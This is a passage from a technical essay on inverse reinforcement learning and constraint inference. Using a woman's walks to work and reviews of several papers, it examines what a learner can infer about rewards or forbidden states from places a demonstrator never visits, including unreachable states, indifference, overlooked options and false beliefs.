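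Results that hold in the limit of unlimited data also don't show how much data a learner needs. The theorems treat a state with a reward of −1,000 as reachable, but at the rate worked out earlier, no record will be long enough to include a visit to it. The theorems also assume that the noisy model is true, and there may be some actions that people would never take, even by accident. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) notes that data from real people differ observably from data generated by standard models of noisy choice, and that a slight error in such a model might cause a large error in the inferred reward.

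### When the demonstrator never errs

For an exactly optimal demonstrator, most of the theory describes the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Definitions differ on where the behaviour must be optimal. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), earlier work required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state at every step. To apply that definition to the woman, the learner would have to know how she would leave the yard if she were ever in it, which her walks never show. Lazzati and colleagues require only that no policy has a higher expected return from the start than the expert's.

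Under their Theorem 3.1, a reward function belongs to the new set exactly when, in every state of the expert's support, the expert's action is at least as good as any alternative for every way of continuing outside the support, including the best one. What the expert would do outside the support is irrelevant, because a policy that copies the expert inside it never leaves it. Any reward function feasible under the old definition is feasible under the new one, and the two sets coincide if the expert's policy can reach every state at every step.

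The yard with two exits shows how much this leaves open. Call the yard's reward y, and the rewards of leaving past the hives and over the flowerbed h and f. Going round has a return of −2, so the reward function is feasible if

y + max(h, f) ≤ −2.

The learner can conclude only that crossing the yard by the better exit is worth at most −2. The yard may have a reward of −1 and exits with rewards of −1 and −8, in either order. It may instead have a reward of +50 and two exits with rewards of −60 each. One exit may have a reward of −1,000,000 if the other is bad enough to keep her out. Avoidance is therefore still informative under Theorem 3.1, though the theorem's statement about behaviour outside the support might suggest otherwise. It gives an upper bound on the value of leaving the support, but does not reveal which state or action is responsible for the low value.

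If the gate is locked, this upper bound disappears too. The demonstrator cannot enter the yard from any state in the support, so no inequality contains y, h or f, and all three can take any value. The yard is outside the support whether the gate is open or locked, so the learner can distinguish the two cases only if it knows about the gate.

Lazzati and colleagues point out that a fixed set of recordings, however large, cannot reveal the effects of actions nobody has recorded. The feasible set of reward functions depends on those effects, so a learner cannot determine it unless the data cover every action in every state. Lazzati and colleagues therefore aim for two substitutes, the largest learnable set inside the feasible set and the smallest learnable set that contains it. The learner then has to plan with many reward functions instead of one.

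### The vase in the corner

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposes that a learner with no recordings can sometimes infer people's preferences from the state in which they have left the world. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice move, but it can see that the vase is unbroken. If she had been walking about the room without caring about vases, she would probably have broken it by now.

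Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, models Alice as Boltzmann-rational and assumes that she acted for T steps before the robot arrived. A state's reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. The probability of the present state under a given set of weights is the sum of the probabilities of all the pasts that end in it, and the algorithm looks for weights that make this probability high. For each possible past, it computes how the weights would have to change to make that past more likely. It averages these changes, giving more influence to pasts that are more probable given the present state and the current weights, then adjusts the weights accordingly and repeats. A bell-shaped prior keeps the weights from growing without limit. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one in its instructions and acts on the sum.

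Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds with known dynamics and handwritten features. They compared a robot using it with three others. One only followed its instructions, another was also penalized for any difference from the features of the initial state, and the third was penalized for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. The table shows which robots behaved as Alice wanted when they knew where she had started.

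| Robot | Vase in the way | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, harder version | Vase in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | no | no | no | no | no |
| Penalty for any change | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Penalty for lost reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Simulating the past | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the room with the vase in the way, the algorithm gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked round the vase. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, because most routes to Alice's door crossed them. The toy train moves along its track whatever Alice does, so its position is no evidence of what she wants. The algorithm gave no weight to any particular position, whereas the robot penalized for change broke the train at once to stop it from moving. When there were two apples in a basket, the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples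 picked, and the robot picked more. In the battery room, one of two batteries was missing and the train was running. The algorithm inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the scene fitted both preferences almost equally well.

The algorithm failed in the room with the vase in the corner. Alice started at the bottom left, and the vase was far from her shortest route but on the robot's. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase. Alice could have reached it, but the detour was so long that she would almost certainly have left it alone even if she had cared nothing for vases. The expected number of breakages was close to zero whether or not she cared, so the unbroken vase was hardly evidence either way. The penalty-based robots spared the vase because they protect the present state without inferring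 whether Alice wants it. For the same reason, they would not put a battery in the train when it needed one.

The algorithm succeeded in the same room when Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point and let it assume that every state was equally likely. Some of the possible pasts then began at the purple door, from which her shortest route to her destination would have gone through the vase. For a simplified calculation, suppose that an Alice who does not care about vases would break the vase half the time if she started on ten of the room's fifty squares, and never if she started on the other forty. If the robot knows that she started on one of the forty, an unbroken vase has a likelihood ratio of 1 in favour of her caring. If it knows that she started on one of the ten, the ratio is 2. If it does not know where she started, an Alice who does not care would leave the vase intact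 90% of the time, so the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The drop from 2 to 1.1 fits their finding that uncertainty about the starting point made the negative weight smaller in the room where the vase was in her way.

Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to the algorithm no longer overfitting to a few trajectories. But if Alice did start at the bottom left, she never came near the vase, and the robot was right about it because it considered risks that the vase had never faced. If the same corner had held a heap of dry leaves that she would happily have kicked through, the same reasoning would have given the leaves a negative weight too. The assumption is easier to defend for a real room. People have entered it from every side over the years, so a vase that is still standing has probably survived many opportunities to break. But the learner needs some reason to believe those opportunities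 existed, because an unbroken vase is evidence only if people could have broken it. For the same reason, the method would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there regardless of what they do.

The number of steps T sets how many opportunities the algorithm assumes Alice had, like the number of trips N in the walk to work. Suppose that if Alice didn't care about the vase, she would have a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. After 10 steps, an unbroken vase is 1.1 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. After 100 steps it is 2.7 times as likely, and after 1,000 steps about 23,000 times. If T is smaller than the number of steps she needs to reach the vase, she can't break it in the model, so its survival is no evidence about whether she cares.

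Shah and colleagues varied T, the assumed length of Alice's past, while leaving her starting point unknown. When T was too small, the robot did worse, because one or two actions could have served many goals. When T was too large, the robot still learned what it should not do, since a longer past is stronger evidence that Alice was avoiding the vase. But it became worse at inferring what she wanted it to do. For example, if Alice had picked only two apples in a hundred steps, she could not have wanted apples very much. In the battery room, a hundred-step past made sense only if Alice had waited until the 98th step to put the battery in the train, which hardly any reward function would explain. At worst, the robot did about as well as if it had followed only its instructions, which would lead it to break the vase in the room that has one.

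## States that were costly to reach or irrelevant to the task

Even when a gate is open, the woman may avoid a place only because it is out of her way. Suppose she likes a walled garden across a canal, so its reward is 3, but going through it would add 6 to the cost of her walk. Her chance of going through it on a given morning is 1 / (1 + e^(6 − 3)), or 4.7%. She is equally likely to cut across a yard that has a reward of −5 but reduces the cost of her walk by 2. A learner that sees only her morning walks therefore has the same evidence about the garden, which she likes, and the yard, which she dislikes.

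The difference matters when the learner acts from a different starting point. If the woman asks a robot to plan a walk for her on the far side of the canal, she can reach the garden without a detour. But a robot that had mistaken −3 for the garden's own reward would steer her around it.

A learner that knows the detour cost can separate it from the garden's reward, and the woman's other trips may show the costs of the bridge and the extra stretches of pavement. The learner can also look for trips on which the garden was less out of the way, since a few of these can reveal more than many trips on which it was hard to reach. Suppose she walked to work 300 times, with a detour cost of 6, and to a dentist beside the garden 30 times, with a detour cost of −1, and never entered the garden. The 300 walks to work put the garden's reward below about 1.4, which leaves room for her to like it. The 30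 trips to the dentist put it below about −3.2.

### Costs that come after the state

The penalty for visiting a state may also come later. Suppose a bench by the river has a reward of 2, but the only way back up is a steep path with a reward of −8. Stopping at the bench is worth a total of −6, so she hardly ever does. As with the two exits from the yard, her walks are evidence only about the total. If a learner assigned the whole −6 to the bench, it would wrongly conclude that she still wanted to avoid the bench after somebody built a lift.

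Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) deal with this in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, where they compare short stretches of an expert's behaviour with alternatives. They score each stretch by adding its rewards to an estimate of the best return available from its final state. Without that estimate, going down to the bench would look better than staying on the road, because the comparison would stop before the climb.

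A demonstrator may also avoid a harmless state because it leads to a forbidden one. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) consider states in which every action is forbidden. An agent in such a state would have to break a rule, so their method also forbids any action that is certain to lead there, and repeats this step until it finds no more such actions. If a slope ends in a forbidden pit and nobody can stop or turn back on it, the method forbids the slope too. A careful demonstrator would avoid the slope only because of the pit.

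### Passing up a better route

Avoidance reveals most about a state's value when the route through that state was otherwise better. With a detour cost of 0, ten trips by the plain route are about 1,000 times as likely if X is terrible as if it is neutral. With a detour cost of −2, as for the yard, they are about 1.7 billion times as likely.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) includes a cartoon in which an agent can reach its goal over either of two bridges and earns more the sooner it arrives. The expert takes the longer route over the upper bridge because there is a lion on the lower one. The learner trains in a simulator without the lion, but it can tell from the expert's choice that something is wrong with the lower bridge. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) gives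 the example of a self-driving car that can infer an obstacle from the sudden swerve of the car in front, before its own sensors detect it.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this inference. They assume that the learner knows the reward and that the expert's trajectory is the best one that obeys an unknown constraint. From any point on that trajectory, they compare the expert's next few actions with an alternative sequence, scoring each by its rewards plus the best permitted return from where it ends. If the alternative scores higher, at least one of its steps must break the constraint, because otherwise the expert could have improved on the best permitted trajectory by taking those steps and then continuing in the best permitted way. If the alternative scores the same or lower, the expert's failure to take it doesn't show whether the constraint forbids it.

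The argument also requires the learner and the demonstrator to agree about what is better. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) mentions drivers who prefer a longer, more scenic route. A learner that considered only travel time would see such a driver avoid the motorway every day and might conclude that it was closed.

A demonstrator's mistakes can also make permitted states look forbidden. According to *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), some earlier methods assume that every trajectory that would have earned more than the demonstration must violate some constraint. Under that assumption, if the woman takes one wrong turn, every shorter route from there to her office is suspected of violating one.

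### Looking for the missing trips

Scobee and Sastry's method uses the Boltzmann model, so it allows for mistakes by the demonstrator. The learner starts with a nominal reward and a nominal model that includes everything the demonstrator might conceivably do. In their example, the nominal model covers cars in general, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below 4 m/s² because its engine is weak. The learner has to infer these limits from the car's behaviour. Each limit is a constraint, meaning a state, action or feature that the demonstrator may not or cannot use. The method does not distinguish between legal and physical limits.

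If C is a set of constraints, the probability of N recorded trips is

exp(sum of their returns) / Z(C)^N,

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(return) over all the trajectories that C permits. (Scobee and Sastry fold β into the rewards.) If C rules out any recorded trip, the probability is zero. The returns of the recorded trips do not depend on C, so the most likely C is the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible without ruling out any of them. It removes the trajectories that were most probable under the nominal model and that never occurred.

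In the example with two routes, Z is 1 + e^(x − c) when the route through X is open and 1 when X is forbidden. Forbidding X therefore makes ten trips by the plain route (1 + e^(x − c))¹⁰ times as likely, just as giving X a very negative reward would.

Trying every combination of constraints would take too long, so the algorithm adds one at a time:

1. For every state, action and feature, it computes the share of trajectories that would include it at some point if the demonstrator followed the current model.
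2. Among those that appear in no recorded trip, it forbids the one with the largest share.
3. It recomputes the shares with the new constraint in place and repeats.

Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rounds the chosen constraints remove at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and never falls below 63%.

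The algorithm stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by no more than a threshold. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the recorded one. Forbidding an unvisited state that the model puts on a share s of trips reduces the divergence by −log(1 − s). With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, the algorithm therefore forbids an unvisited state only if the model puts it on more than 9.5% of trips.

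They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but as a result the algorithm does not account for how much evidence it has. If X is neutral and c is 0, its share is 50%, so the algorithm forbids X after a single trip by the plain route, on a likelihood ratio of only 2. If c is 3, the share is 4.7% and the algorithm will never forbid X, even though 300 trips without a visit would be about 2 million times as likely if X were forbidden as if it were neutral. Under this rule, more demonstrations help only by visiting harmless states, which the algorithm can then no longer forbid.

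Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can never infer that a state is forbidden if a demonstration visits it even once, including when the state really is off limits. If a woman who is late for a meeting crosses a private yard once in 200 mornings, the algorithm can never forbid the yard, whereas a learner that estimated rewards would give it a low reward. Scobee and Sastry avoid this problem by assuming that every demonstration obeys the constraints.

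### A missed action and three false obstacles

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a 9-by-9 grid. An agent moved from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, one cell at a time in any of eight directions, and lost reward in proportion to the distance it covered. The true model also contained forbidden states, actions and features. The algorithm correctly identified constraints of all three types but missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. No demonstration contained this move, but its absence was unsurprising because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make it even if it were allowed.

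For the second test, Scobee and Sastry used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, and mapped the paths to a grid of one-foot squares. The learner took its nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty, so it could compare how people walked with and without the obstacle. It correctly located an obstacle in the middle, but also marked three squares where there was nothing. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the ones it had marked already made visits to the others unlikely. Scobee and Sastry note that finding the rest of the obstacle would require a lower threshold, which could also produce more false constraints.

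### Why an unrestricted search forbids everything

If the algorithm could forbid any combination of states and actions and had no stopping rule, it would forbid everything absent from the record. Each such constraint removes trajectories from Z but none from the record, so it can only make the recorded trips more likely. In the woman's case, the most likely set of constraints would close every street in the city except those on her way to work.

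Any limit on the inferred constraints therefore has to come from outside the data. Scobee and Sastry suggest a library of plausible constraints, a penalty on the number of constraints, or a greedy search with a threshold, which is what they use. The candidate constraints should also cover regions of equal size, because a larger region can account for more of a demonstrator's departures from the best path just by being larger. For this reason, Stocking and colleagues divided a pendulum's possible positions and speeds into 100 equal cells.

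A model can match the recorded trips closely even when many of its inferred constraints are false. This happened in Scobee and Sastry's grid world when they used fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold. The proportion of inferred constraints that were false rose as they lowered the threshold and fell as they added demonstrations.

Later methods often replace the list of candidates with a neural network, and they face the same difficulty. *How To Not Drive* (2021) describes a procedure that repeatedly forbids whichever state-action pair a simulated driver uses most among those no expert uses. It also describes a model trained to estimate how similar a pair is to the expert data. Such a model can treat unfamiliar situations as forbidden.

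Anwar and colleagues train a network to classify state-action pairs as permitted or forbidden, with an extra term that favours "permitted". They trained it on demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot that could move backwards more easily than forwards but was forbidden to go more than 3 units back. They then applied the learned constraint to a simple point-shaped robot and to the four-legged one with two legs disabled. Both performed as well as experts. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented all violations, but the robots that obeyed them earned less reward than robots trained without constraints. Anwar and colleagues suggest that those constraints forbade too many state-action pairs. Counting violations cannot reveal this error, because a robot that never moves also commits no violations.

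### Indifference

Learners are especially prone to infer false constraints when a state is neutral and takes no extra effort to visit, but the demonstrator happens to ignore it. Suppose a path through a park splits around a fountain, and the two sides are equally good. Under the Boltzmann model, a woman with no preference goes left on about half of her walks, so if she always goes right, the learner takes this as evidence that the left side is worse.

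A perfect optimiser who breaks ties by habit, however, could go right ten thousand times, and her walks would show only that the left side is no better than the right. The left might be equally good or far worse. Under the Boltzmann model, an indifferent person would choose each side about equally often, so always going right counts as evidence that she dislikes the left, even when it is only habit.

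Shah, Lisowska and colleagues encountered the problem on a 6-by-6 grid of mixed terrain. Two types of simulated expert travelled from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. One preferred grass and the other rock, and neither could enter water. The algorithm, MOCI, received ten unlabelled trajectories from each type and learned both sets of preferences while looking for constraints that all the experts shared. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles, including one at the top right. The researchers attribute this to the limited coverage of the data, since these tiles lay in regions "simply ignored by the expert's specific goals".

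Demonstrators with different tastes should help, because a tile that offers nothing to someone who likes grass may attract someone who likes rock. But all the experts on this grid had the same start and destination, so some tiles were of no use to any of them. Demonstrators with different destinations would probably help more, because a state that is far from one person's route may be on another's. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for one constraint to fit several tasks. It trains a classifier to separate the states that experts visit from those that a reward-maximising policy visits under the current constraint. If neither the experts nor the policy visit a state on any task, the classifier has no data about it and can only extrapolate.

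Control theory explains precisely why a demonstration does not reveal irrelevant constraints. Part of Zhang and colleagues' method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the best permitted trajectory satisfies under suitable assumptions. Each constraint has a multiplier, which measures how much the expert would gain if the constraint were relaxed slightly. The multiplier is zero wherever the trajectory stays clear of the constraint's boundary. So if an expert never touches a wall, the conditions hold wherever the wall is, as long as it does not block the trajectory.

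### Counting similar routes

The chance of one half at the fountain assumes one route on each side. A more detailed map might divide the left side into three lanes, or the right side into nine. The table shows how this affects the evidence from ten trips that all miss X, if every route is equally good when X is neutral.

| Plain routes on the map | Routes through X on the map | Chance of passing through a neutral X on one trip | How many times likelier ten misses are if X is terrible |
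|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | about 1 million |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 10 billion |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 18 |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 2.9 |

The park and the woman's walks are the same in every row. In the Boltzmann model, drawing k routes through X instead of one has the same effect as adding log k to X's reward.

The layout of a grid affects how much avoiding a square reveals. On a 5-by-5 grid where every step goes right or down, there are 70 shortest walks from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Of these, 36 pass through the centre and only one through the top-right corner. If a demonstrator chooses among these walks at random, except to avoid terrible squares, and ten walks all miss both squares, the evidence favours the centre being terrible rather than neutral by about 1,400 to 1. For the corner, the ratio is about 1.15 to 1. But a person who always goes down and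 then across misses both squares on every walk because of that habit.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether adding similar versions of a route changes people's choices as the Boltzmann model predicts. They showed 40 online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short routes round it, and 47.5% chose the left one. Another 37 participants also saw two more routes on the right, similar to the original right-hand one. The Boltzmann model predicted that the proportion going left would fall to 23%, but 41% went left.

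Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS, which divides the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how many trajectories are similar to it, so three near-copies count roughly as one. LESS predicted that 47.5% of people would still go left. The observed 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The second group was small, so extra routes may still have some effect. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three routes on the right over the others.

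If LESS is closer to the truth, the Boltzmann model overstates the evidence against X when the map has many versions of the route through X and understates it when the map has many versions of the plain route. In the table row with nine routes through X, LESS would give a ratio near 1,000 instead of 10 billion if it treated the nine routes as copies.

That depends on which features the learner uses to measure similarity. The two pavements of a street look alike on a map but not to someone who is afraid of a dog on one of them. LESS was also not always more consistent than the Boltzmann model. In another experiment, 12 people moved a robot arm by hand to show how it should carry a coffee mug. There were too many possible movements to list, so the learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop and the learner used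 one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent results across samples of up to 100 alternatives. When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

### How often inferred constraints are false

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, adapted Scobee and Sastry's method to environments with random outcomes, where an agent may accept a small risk of entering a bad state. They used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in the wrong direction. The first three constraints the algorithm added made the demonstrations much more likely. The fifth was also correct but increased the likelihood less, and the sixth was false. True constraints remained outside the area the demonstrators had used, but the algorithm chose a harmless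 state on the edge of that area. Demonstrators could easily have strayed to the edge, so the lack of visits there was presumably more surprising than the lack of visits further out.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues ran MOCI on 50 random sets of demonstrations. On average, it found about 96% of the forbidden states and wrongly marked about 2% of the permitted ones. Because there were many more permitted states than forbidden ones, about 13% of the states MOCI marked were harmless. The figure was 14% for a version that assumed all the experts had the same preferences, so telling the two types of expert apart did little to prevent false constraints.

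MOCI made the most errors of this kind with only one demonstration, and the rate levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew. With 20 demonstrations, it rose slightly as the grid grew from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10, because the same number of demonstrations covered less of the grid. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues also note that forbidding an unvisited state changes the likelihood greatly if the state is on the best paths, but hardly at all if it is at the periphery. MOCI should therefore be less likely to mark remote states as forbidden than states on a good route that no expert happened to use.

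Zhang and colleagues designed a method to learn constraints without any data from trajectories that break them. It learns from permitted demonstrations how the world responds to actions, then simulates small changes to the expert's actions. If a simulated alternative scores higher than the expert's behaviour, the method uses it as an example of something forbidden. They tested the method in four simulated mazes by dividing the area that was both marked as forbidden and truly forbidden by the area that was either. The average was 0.707, against 0.425 for the strongest earlier method in the comparison, which also used data that might include violations. If the marked and forbidden areas were equal in size, about 17% of the area the new method marked would be harmless, compared with about 40% for the earlier one.

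These scores measure how well a method identifies which positions are forbidden, but not how well it estimates how many are, because Zhang and colleagues always marked the 15% of positions that each method rated most likely to be forbidden. Their proof guarantees that at least one step of a better alternative is forbidden, but their training procedure raises the average rating of all its steps, so it may mark harmless steps as well. They report that a substantial proportion of the states along such alternatives were forbidden. They do not expect the proof's assumptions, such as a perfectly optimal expert, to hold exactly in practice.

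In a simpler version of the problem, the learner knows the type of constraint and has to estimate only one number. For two simulated robots, this number was how far back they could go, and the true limit was −3 for both. From a single expert trajectory for each robot, Zhang and colleagues' method estimated −2.98 for one and −2.05 for the other. The second estimate wrongly excludes almost a whole unit of permitted positions. Zhang and colleagues link the error to that robot's demonstration, which was further from optimal. The method never forbids anything the expert did, so this expert must have gone no further back than −2.05, although it could have gone to −3.

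## Options the demonstrator overlooked or the record left out

The sum in the Boltzmann formula should run over the demonstrator's *choice set*, the routes she was actually choosing among. A route can be open, short and on the learner's map without belonging to that set. The woman may have overlooked the yard, misjudged it because she believes a fierce dog still lives there, or crossed it only when nobody was recording. In each case the learner counts zero visits, even though she never rejected the yard knowing what it was really like.

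### Routes she never thought of

Let q be the chance that the woman ever thinks of crossing a neutral yard. If it never occurs to her, she misses the yard on every trip, just as she would if the gate were locked. The probability of N trips without a visit to a neutral yard is therefore

(1 − q) + q × (1 − p)^N,

where p is again her chance of a visit on one trip once she has the yard in mind. This never falls below 1 − q, so the likelihood ratio against a neutral yard never exceeds 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.9 the limit is 10, however many trips the learner sees. A learner that began by thinking that one yard in a hundred is terrible could never become more than about 9% sure that this one is.

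This limit is lower still if the gate may also be locked. If there is a 10% chance that the gate is locked and a 10% chance that she has overlooked an open one, the ratio cannot exceed 5.3. The learner does learn about her attention from the long record. If the yard is neutral, ten trips without a visit make it 99% likely that she never thought of it.

The limit depends on the oversight being permanent. If she instead has an independent 0.9 chance of thinking of the yard each morning, the chance that she stays out of it on one trip is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Ten such trips give a ratio of about 395, which keeps growing with more trips. An independent chance each day seems less realistic, because someone who has overlooked a gate all week will probably keep overlooking it. Ten different people who each stay out of the yard on a single trip also give a ratio of about 395, if each has an independent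 10% chance of overlooking it.

### When the learner has the wrong list

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing among. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

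If the shopper bought something that was not on the robot's list, the robot could detect that the list was wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe default behaviour. The robot cannot detect an overlooked option this way, because everything the shopper buys is on the list.

They sorted the remaining errors by whether the best option is in both the person's real choice set and the set the robot assumes, or only in the assumed set. They also sorted them by whether the assumed set is part of the real set, contains all of it and more, or only partly overlaps with it. They then simulated each class of error in four 20-by-20 grids containing patches of lava. The robot knew the reward for reaching the goal but not the penalties for lava and for each step. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in a randomly drawn choice set, and the robot interpreted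 it with the Boltzmann formula, once using the right choice set and once using a wrong one. *Regret* is the return the robot lost by using the wrong set. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to move the robot's estimate closer to the truth.

| Class | Who has the best option | Robot's list compared with the person's choice set | Effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret |
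|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | both | part of it | tends to be too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | both | contains it and more | tends to be too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | both | overlaps with it | tends to be too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | robot's list only | contains it and more | tends to be too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | robot's list only | overlaps with it | no clear tendency | 2.059 |

The overlooked yard belongs to class B2 if crossing it is better than going round, and to A2 if crossing is worse. In the second case, the learner's mistaken assumption that she noticed the yard does little harm, because the learner is still right that the street is better.

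The effect on confidence is the opposite of that in the yard example. A woman who knows only one route reveals nothing by taking it, so a learner that assumes she had two becomes too confident. In the grids, the simulated people had options of their own to choose from, and robots with over-long lists of options were usually less certain of the penalties than they should have been. An over-long list can therefore make a learner too confident or not confident enough, and the grid results do not show that it makes a learner cautious about a particular state.

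Freedman and colleagues also prove that some of these errors cancel out. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to assume the first when the second is real as the reverse. Whatever the robot loses in one case it gains in the other, so its expected regret is zero. This explains the matching figures for A1 and A2. But maps list many routes that a person has never considered, and people presumably know fewer routes that are missing from the map, so the two mistakes are unlikely to be equally common in real life.

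In a fifth grid, the simulated person made a more realistic error. They considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean "end". They therefore overlooked the best trajectory, which avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and demonstrated a long route that passed through some lava. The robot learned as if they had considered the safe trajectory and rejected it. Its regret was 0.666, a third of the reward for reaching the goal.

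In class B3, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, the person knew only two very poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included the chosen route but not the worse one, and its other routes were all shorter with less lava. The person therefore seemed to have picked the longest route with the most lava, and the robot inferred that they preferred long routes and lava. A learner could make the same mistake about the woman if she knew only two noisy roads to work and took the quieter one, but the learner believed that she had turned down a footpath through the woods. Such reversals were rare but caused high regret. A single run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of B3's average regret over 24 runs, while the median regret was 0 in every class.

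Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since a list that includes the ones the person really rejected makes the robot less likely to infer the complete reverse of that person's preferences. For unvisited states, however, every added route that the demonstrator never thought of becomes another one she seems to have refused. Giving each added route its own probability q of having occurred to her would reduce this problem and keep the protection against reversal, but the learner would then need estimates of q.

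### A test for attention

Economists usually infer preferences by assuming that people consider every available option. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2011), in *Revealed Attention*, drop this assumption and show how an observer can work out from a person's choices both what she prefers and what she paid attention to. Their test is to remove an option she did not choose. If her choice changes, she must have noticed that option.

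Suppose the woman can walk to work by the street, through the yard or along a canal path, and always takes the street. When the council closes the yard, she switches to the canal. This would be odd if she had considered all three routes, because losing a route she never used should not affect her choice between the other two. The explanation is that she overlooked the canal while the yard was open, then looked around when it closed and found the canal better than the street. If she had never noticed the yard, closing it would have changed nothing for her. So she had noticed the yard and still took the street, which means she prefers the street to the yard. We could not have concluded this only from the fact that she never used the yard.

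If the demonstrator changes her route after the yard closes, the learner can infer that she had noticed the yard, assuming that removing an unnoticed option does not change what she pays attention to. If she keeps to the street, the learner can't tell whether she noticed the yard and disliked it or never knew it was there. A demonstrator who chooses noisily will sometimes switch routes for no reason, so the learner has to compare how often she used the street and the canal before and after the closure.

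### Places she misjudged

When the woman knows about the yard, her choice depends on what she believes it is like. If she thinks crossing has a reward of −10 because of the dog, but the dog died last year and the true reward is 0, she will avoid the yard exactly as if the reward were −10. Her estimate takes the place of x in the formula for p, and observing more walks cannot reveal how far that estimate is from the true reward.

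False beliefs can also make a record misleading about places the demonstrator wanted to reach. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that turns out to be closed. A learner that assumes she knew about the closure will infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink. Her walk is evidence that she values the café, even though she never enters it.

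Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for such mistakes. It uses Bayes' rule to infer jointly what a person likes, what they believe, how noisily they choose and how they discount future rewards. One possibility it considers is that the person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since the $110 counts for only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these count for $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30 she switches to the $100, since she then faces the same choice as in the first case.

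In one example, the shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A "naive" walker takes it without foreseeing the temptation and ends up eating doughnuts. A "sophisticated" walker with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. A learner that assumed she planned consistently might infer from her detour that she dislikes the doughnut shop, when she is avoiding it because she would find it hard to resist.

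The same detour has another explanation, because it passes a noodle shop that is closed in one version of the example. If the walker believed the shop was open, her route is most plausible under the model when she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes them. She visits the same places either way, so the value the learner assigns to the noodle shop depends on the beliefs it attributes to her.

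Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with those of human judges. When 71 people wrote explanations for one of the two walks, their three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the model's, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both. In another test, 50 people saw a walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the judges also thought so, whereas a model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts.

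That last result is weaker than it looks, since 54% of 50 people is 27 against 23, and the reported margin of 7 points includes an even split. It does show that people do not simply assume the most frequent choice is the favourite. But agreement with human judges is a modest standard, because the judges may share the model's mistakes, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

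### Demonstrators who do not look far ahead

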